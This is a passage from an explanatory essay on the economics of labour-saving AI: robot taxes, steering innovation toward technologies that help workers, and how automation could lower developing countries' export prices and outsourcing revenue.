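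The tax system is the most powerful tool governments have for steering. Labour is the most heavily taxed input, which encourages firms to replace it, so Korinek and Stiglitz would cut taxes on labour or even subsidise it. Governments would have to replace the lost revenue, perhaps with the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood favour. Korinek also suggests targeted taxes on technologies that purely replace workers, and a robot tax is the obvious example.

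Other economists' models support a small robot tax at most. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), Ryota Nakatani of the International Monetary Fund and Hiroaki Miyamoto of Hitotsubashi University model an American economy in which robots compete with unskilled workers. They make robots 50 per cent more productive, let investment adjust fully, and give any extra tax revenue to the unskilled. The best annual tax on the value of robots is then zero, because taxing robots leaves the economy with too few productive machines. If robots become three times as productive, the best rate is 1 per cent, which is also the highest rate that Thuemmel (2023) found in an earlier model. The best rate approaches 10 per cent only when robots can replace unskilled workers far more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 20 instead of 1.9.

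These results fit the claim that steering matters most where safety nets work badly. The government in this model can send money straight to the workers who lose out, so a robot tax adds little. In July 2026, Nakatani and Miyamoto found the largest gains from a much higher consumption tax, whereas in an earlier version they had recommended cutting that tax in the baseline case. The best robot tax was zero in both versions.

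Nakatani and Miyamoto compare only long-run outcomes, so a temporary tax could still be worthwhile. Investors take years to adjust, and workers who are too old to retrain eventually retire. Costinot and Werning found that the best tax on robots may fall as automation deepens, even while inequality grows. This also suggests treating a robot tax as a transitional measure.

### Can anyone tell which technologies help workers?

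Taxing particular technologies to protect workers requires knowing which ones hurt them. In *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea*, a 2023 article in his newsletter Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that nobody knows this. He asks readers to imagine being in 1870 with a list of coming inventions, such as cars, electricity and mass production, and sorting them into those that would help workers and those that would harm them. People could have named jobs that each invention would destroy, but they had no way to count the ones it would create. A mathematical model would not help, because its answer depends on elasticities that can't be inferred from past technologies. Smith also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but by 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of them.

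The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, adds in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that one invention leads to another. Automatic telephone switches put many operators out of work, and those who found new jobs often earned less. But later cohorts of young women found jobs in other industries without a large fall in wages, and the switches eventually led to modern digital networks. Blocking the switches to protect operators would have blocked those networks too. EIG would instead help displaced workers directly.

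Smith and EIG were criticising the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, or steering in general, rather than Korinek and Stiglitz. Their objection still applies to Korinek and Stiglitz, who reclassified ride-sharing platforms between April and August 2020 with no new data on drivers.

Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson (2026), all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, include such data in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a policy paper for the Brookings Institution. They count 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, while the drivers' average annual earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average. Part of the fall may come from newcomers who drive only a few hours a week. Even with hindsight, it's hard to say whether the technology was good for workers, because it gave many more people a job they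 chose to take but exposed experienced drivers to much more competition.

Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the more fundamental an innovation is, the harder it is to foresee its effects, which is a large concession in a paper about AI. But they argue that people have a sense of who will gain from much ordinary innovation, and that innovators may know when officials do not. The government could also commit in advance to taxing or subsidising a technology once its effects are clear.

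The American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, also believes that businesses know more than planners, but concludes in *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) that planners should therefore leave the choice to businesses. This overlooks the fact that a company that knows its product will cut wages has no commercial reason to act on that knowledge. A promise of later taxes would give it one, if it believed that a future government would keep the promise. The government would also have to work out which technology had caused which change in wages, which Smith thinks is daunting even with full historical data.

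The knowledge problem is much less serious for the broad measures. A government can cut taxes on labour without forecasting how a particular machine will turn out, and a works council can judge a machine already on offer. Smith himself wants stronger unions and a larger welfare state, and suggests a profit tax that rises automatically when labour's share of income gets too low. The reasoning for this tax is similar to that behind Korinek's Seed Universal Income.

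### What the wage record shows

Korinek's evidence that workers are already losing out is mostly long-run. Since 1980, American output per head has roughly doubled in real terms, while the median real wage has risen by barely 10 per cent. In his memo, Korinek named globalisation and institutional changes among the causes, but in the later article he treats the gap as a sign that technology is leaving workers behind. The figures alone can't show that technology is responsible, and the Economic Policy Institute blames the slow wage growth on policies that favoured employers. Most of the period also predates modern AI.

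The evidence on industrial robots is more direct. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that blue-collar workers' earnings fell in the parts of the United States where firms installed the most robots. Smith cites three experiments from 2023 in which generative AI made people better at their work. Those experiments measured performance but not pay or hiring, and in the steering model a more productive worker can end up earning less.

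Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 52 per cent of American workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 42 per cent expected it to reduce their opportunities, compared with 30 per cent of non-users. The difference may be because users understand the tools better or because they work in more exposed occupations.

### Has the market failed?

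Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds: those that augment labour, augment capital, automate tasks, spread expertise to less skilled people, or create new tasks. They consider only the last kind clearly pro-worker. In Korinek and Stiglitz's automation model, by contrast, inventing new tasks and holding back automation have the same effect.

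Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it also lowers its market value. Universal schooling reduced the wage premium for literacy, yet it is not generally considered bad for workers. Korinek and Stiglitz's planner avoids this difficulty by weighing gains and losses person by person. The gains of the newly literate count for more than the losses of the clerks whose pay they undercut, because the newly literate are poorer.

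Gans also asks what market failure in AI is equivalent to a factory not paying for the damage its pollution causes. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several. Managers may automate to weaken a union or to cut wages that exceed what workers could earn elsewhere, even if total output falls. Large AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation. Acemoglu's group, like Unger and Narayanan, also blames the culture of computer science, whose highest goal it takes to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human abilities.

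Gans finds it hard to connect these failures with the nine policies the three economists propose, and he is right about some of them. Fostering government expertise in AI, for example, is sensible whether or not the market has failed. But the link is clear for their proposal to tax hiring and training no more heavily than equipment and software. They would also use the government's buying power, since public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health spending. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records, the share using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that a government can speed up the adoption of a technology it has chosen, which is easier than choosing one that raises wages.

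Korinek and Stiglitz would answer Gans that their planner steers even when the market works perfectly, because the losers get no compensation. Gans also wants more equal incomes, so the dispute is mainly about whether transfers can achieve them. Korinek and Stiglitz also point to market failures. Firms may choose less productive methods to make workers replaceable, and they don't pay for the satisfaction or misery their technology causes.

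Acemoglu and colleagues refer readers to Korinek and Stiglitz for the theory but expect work to last longer. They wrote in February 2026 that AGI was a distant goal and that AI would usually work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. If they are right, labour keeps its value and steering stays worthwhile for a long time. If AI advances faster than they expect, the economy reaches the threshold sooner, and the institutions that pay people without work become urgent.

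### Who would do the steering?

A government that knew which technologies to favour might still favour the wrong ones under pressure from companies. EIG warns that a few large companies dominate AI and understand it better than any regulator, so they could shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. The danger is greatest when the goal is vague, as "helping workers" is. A company could hire economists to argue that its product assists workers while its competitor's replaces them. A general cut in labour taxes leaves less room for lobbying than a separate tax rate for each technology.

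Korinek and Stiglitz turned to steering partly because they doubted that politicians would sustain large transfers. But steering needs political support too. In the example, cutting automation from 40 to 30 per cent of tasks costs capital owners more than a quarter of their income, and they would presumably fight it as hard as a tax. Steering may be easier to pass because its cost does not appear in a budget, but that also makes it harder for voters to see what they are paying.

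Stiglitz is not optimistic about American politics. Gioino (2026), in *Fortune* in March, quotes his warning that "economic inequality can be reinforced into political inequality". On that view, delay makes both steering and redistribution harder to enact, because the people who would have to pay for them gain influence as labour loses value.

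## What could labour-saving AI do to developing countries?

Taxes, transfers and steering all need a government with authority over the people who gain from AI, but many of the people who lose may live under a different government. In February 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could make whole countries poorer while the world got richer overall. Cowen had given a similar warning about low-wage exporters. In June 2021, Korinek, Martin Schindler and Stiglitz made the same case without equations in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where Schindler worked.

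### The path that East Asia took

For fifty years, poor countries have got richer most successfully by exporting factory goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to specialise in rice, but it built factories instead. Under Development's *AI could keep poor countries poor*, a newsletter article with data up to 2025, traces the country's exports from wigs and plywood through clothing, ships and steel to semiconductors. Income per head rose from $100 to over $35,000 within a lifetime.

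Exporting gave developing countries jobs, tax revenue and the foreign currency to buy machinery. Their firms also learned to make better products by exporting. When researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen rug workshops in Egypt, those workshops earned 16 to 26 per cent more profit and eventually wove better rugs on the same looms.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect that, because of AI, growth led only by labour-intensive manufactures "will no longer be available as a strategy of development". Jobs that companies can move abroad are often the easiest to automate, and a company with an automated factory has less reason to put it in a low-wage country. This prediction is more confident than the rest of the paper, where they stress how little anyone knows about the pace of AI and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of large labour-saving progress would justify studying it.

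### How a country's exports lose value

In their model of labour-saving progress, a poor country owns nothing but labour. Its workers make parts, which it sells to rich countries in exchange for consumer goods. Rich countries combine the parts with capital *K*, and world output is

*Y* = *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

where *L* is all the labour in the world and *α* is capital's share of income. Automation raises *α*. Each worker makes one part, so the wage equals the price of a part in consumer goods. That price is the poor country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports.

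Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 workers, half of them in the poor country, and automation raises capital's share from 40 to 50 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 132.0 | 141.4 |
| Price of the poor country's exports | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Poor country's income | 39.6 | 35.4 |
| Income of workers in rich countries | 39.6 | 35.4 |
| Income of capital owners in rich countries | 52.8 | 70.7 |

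World output rises by 7 per cent. The poor country exports as much as before but gets 11 per cent fewer goods in return. If its government collects a fixed share of national income, its revenue also falls by 11 per cent, just when more people need help.

Automation can also raise wages, because it raises output and so increases the demand for every input. Wages rise if there are more than *e*^(1/(1 − *α*)) units of capital per worker, or about 5.3 at the starting point of the example, where the world has 2. There, a country loses from automation if it owns less than 47 per cent of the world's average capital per worker, and gains if it owns more. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may gain.

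Korinek and Stiglitz's worst case is a densely populated country that exports textiles and imports food. If its people already live near subsistence, lower export prices would cause hunger. In the June paper, they ask whether rich countries would ignore the hunger or raise barriers to migrants.

As in the single-country models, new investment can reverse the loss. In the example, investors add capital until the return on it is back at its original level. The capital stock is then about 360 units and the wage is 0.95, well above where it started. The loss can be permanent only if production also needs another input in fixed supply. Suppose natural resources earn 30 per cent of income, automation cuts labour's share from 40 to 30 per cent, and each worker starts with 1.5 units of capital. Once investment has fully adjusted, output and the income of resource owners are 30 per cent higher, but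 the wage is 3 per cent lower. Skilled workers could capture the gains in the same way, at the expense of unskilled workers.

### Saving oil and minerals

AI can also reduce the need for natural resources, for instance by making transport networks more efficient. In a matching model, rich countries combine imported resources with skilled labour. Suppose there is half a unit of resources for each unit of skilled labour, and new technology cuts resources' share of income from 30 to 20 per cent. World output again rises by 7 per cent, but the exporters' income falls by 29 per cent. For some oil exporters, that income pays for food and other essentials, and often for much of the state budget.

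Burning less oil is good for the climate, so nobody would want to steer research away from that goal. Exporters of the metals in batteries and microchips could gain. AI's own effect on energy demand is uncertain because data centres use a lot of power. In February, Korinek and Stiglitz thought demand for energy and natural resources would probably fall on balance. By June, they had limited the forecast to carbon-based energy. They gave no estimate to support either version.

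### Superstar countries

An AI system costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so one company can serve the whole world. The more users the company has, the more data it collects, and the harder it is for a newcomer to catch up. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that the profits will go to a few "superstar countries", mainly the United States and China.

Other countries would pay more for their imports, because a monopolist can charge well above cost. They would also lose tax revenue. If a foreign platform takes over local newspapers' advertising business, the newspapers earn less and employ fewer people, while the platform may report its profit elsewhere. Catching up would be harder than it was for South Korea, because private companies hold much of the knowledge that publicly funded research used to make freely available. Korinek and colleagues add that even stealing a leader's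 algorithm might not help for long, since the leader keeps improving it with its users' data.

Poor countries could sell their own data, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would replace much lost income. They describe this mechanism only in words, so unlike for the other two, they give no condition for when a country gains or loses.

### Why compensation stops at the border

In the labour example, capital owners in rich countries gain 17.9 units and workers there lose 4.2. Rich countries' governments can tax the owners, compensate their own workers in full and have 13.7 left. The poor country also loses 4.2, but its government cannot tax anyone who gained. Less than a third of the remaining 13.7 would cover the poor country's loss.

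Transfers between countries are voluntary and small, because governments answer to their own citizens. Korinek and colleagues call a worldwide basic income "still in the realm of fantasy". They hope rich countries will offer fairer rules to avoid a backlash against globalisation. But in the model, rich countries gain from cheaper imports, so fairer rules would be in their interest only if the backlash would cost them more than that gain.

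### What a poor country can do alone

Collecting taxes is hard where many people work informally, but technology can help. Tax offices have long struggled to see what taxi drivers earn, but ride-hailing platforms record nearly every fare. Korinek and Stiglitz would also tax land, monopoly profits and pollution. They would spend the money on services and projects that both employ unskilled workers and serve the poor, such as roads, public transport and care for the elderly. People need schooling to use digital tools, but schooling cannot stop labour's share of income from falling.

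Poor countries mostly adopt technologies that others have invented, so for them steering means choosing among existing technologies. This requires less foresight than steering research does. A government can favour foreign investors who bring labour-intensive methods, or pay advisers to adapt farming software to local soil and weather. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest exporting services such as call centres, image labelling for AI systems, tourism and medical care for foreigners.

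None of this controls world prices. In the example, the poor country's exports sell for 0.71 whether or not its own factories automate, because machines in rich countries determine the price.

### What needs other governments

Rich countries and China largely determine which machines are developed. Several of their policies encourage automation, including low interest rates, tax rules that favour equipment over workers, and immigration limits that keep unskilled labour scarce and expensive. Once a company has developed a self-checkout kiosk for shops that pay high wages, it can install the kiosk cheaply in low-wage countries.

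Taxing multinational companies also needs agreement between countries, because these companies can shift profits abroad through the prices their subsidiaries charge each other. Korinek and Stiglitz would divide a company's worldwide profit between countries by a formula, and want a global minimum tax. If a poor country has 10 per cent of a platform's users but 2 per cent of its sales, it could tax 2 per cent of the profit under a formula based on sales, or 6 per cent under one that gives users and sales equal weight.

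Developing countries could regulate competition without the consent of rich countries. The home governments of large technology companies have little reason to restrain them, and some of these companies are worth more than the annual output of the countries they operate in. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore propose a joint competition authority for developing countries, modelled on what the European Union does for its members.

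They would also shorten patent terms in poor countries. Inventors would lose little, because they earn most of their return in rich markets. International rules already let a government license a patented product to local firms for a fee, but many poor countries lack the capacity to use this right, or fear retaliation if they do. Shorter patents would do more for medicines than for AI, because AI companies can protect their algorithms by keeping them secret.

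Data rules are the most urgent because trade agreements are already setting them. Korinek and Stiglitz say that the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada strengthened the position of technology companies in ways that will be hard to undo. They want large companies to share data and disclose more about how their algorithms work, and they urge developing countries to negotiate together.

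### The case for optimism

AI makes expert advice cheap in the places with the fewest experts. A clinic with no doctor can get medical advice by phone. In a customer-service study that Under Development describes, new agents became 34 per cent more productive with an AI assistant, while the best agents hardly improved. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 per cent. Poor countries can also skip older technology, for example by building wireless networks without first laying cables.

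Korinek and Stiglitz accept much of this, and several of their proposals depend on it. But they argue that the benefits need public investment, because small clinics and schools cannot afford to adapt AI for themselves. Better services at home also bring in little foreign currency, and the services a country can export are often easy to automate.

Another hopeful argument is that companies will keep hiring people as long as people cost less than AI. *Under Development* replies that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 10 to 50 each year. Even at the slower rate, a worker who costs a tenth as much as the AI keeps that advantage for only a year.

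### What has happened so far

The Philippines and India are the best places to look for early damage, since they sell the kind of office work that AI now does. Philippine outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion. Call centres and related services alone added about 60,000 workers that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who argues that mass displacement would show up first in Philippine and Indian unemployment, which has fallen in both countries since 2021.

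National unemployment is too broad a measure for this. Outsourcing provided 3.8 per cent of Philippine jobs in 2024, according to the regional economic monitor AMRO, so losing a tenth of those jobs would raise unemployment by less than half a percentage point. The comparison also starts in a pandemic year.

Hiring looks weaker than total employment. The Philippine industry added 135,000 jobs in 2023, 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. India's largest IT companies hired about 600,000 new graduates in the 2022 financial year and 120,000 in 2025, though part of that fall reflects the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Weaker hiring matters for development because exports raised living standards in East Asia by drawing in new workers each year.

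In July 2026, the Philippine industry association cut its jobs forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million (Ammachchi 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). The low end is below today's level. The association also cut its revenue forecast from $59 billion to between $43.3 and $50.5 billion (Quiambao 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Jobs and revenue fall by almost the same proportion at each end of the range, so the association now expects a smaller industry than it did before, with about the same revenue per worker as in its old forecast. AI could be the cause if it lowers prices or takes away contracts, but so could American proposals to discourage offshoring, or original targets that were too ambitious.

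There is less evidence elsewhere. Bangladesh tripled its garment exports between 2010 and 2024 without adding jobs, which fits the argument about manufacturing, but most of that period came before generative AI. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* reports that AI is less likely to affect jobs in low-income countries than in rich ones. In the 2021 model, though, exporters can still be harmed through world prices, whatever technology their own country uses. For oil exporters, it is hard to separate AI's effect on the price of oil from everything else that moves it.

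Prices are a more direct test of the forecast than jobs, and they show some signs of strain. The rating agency Crisil, in IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026), said that AI was increasing pressure on prices and leading clients to renegotiate contracts, although weak spending in the United States and Europe was also holding back growth. Crisil expected a 5 to 7 per cent fall in the rupee to support revenue, but a weaker rupee also makes India's imports more expensive. A forecast the following month, in IANS's *Indian IT sector’s revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026), was more optimistic. On the freelance platform Upwork, posted hourly rates for translation fell by more than 20 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. Translation is unusually easy to automate, so prices for other services may take longer to fall.
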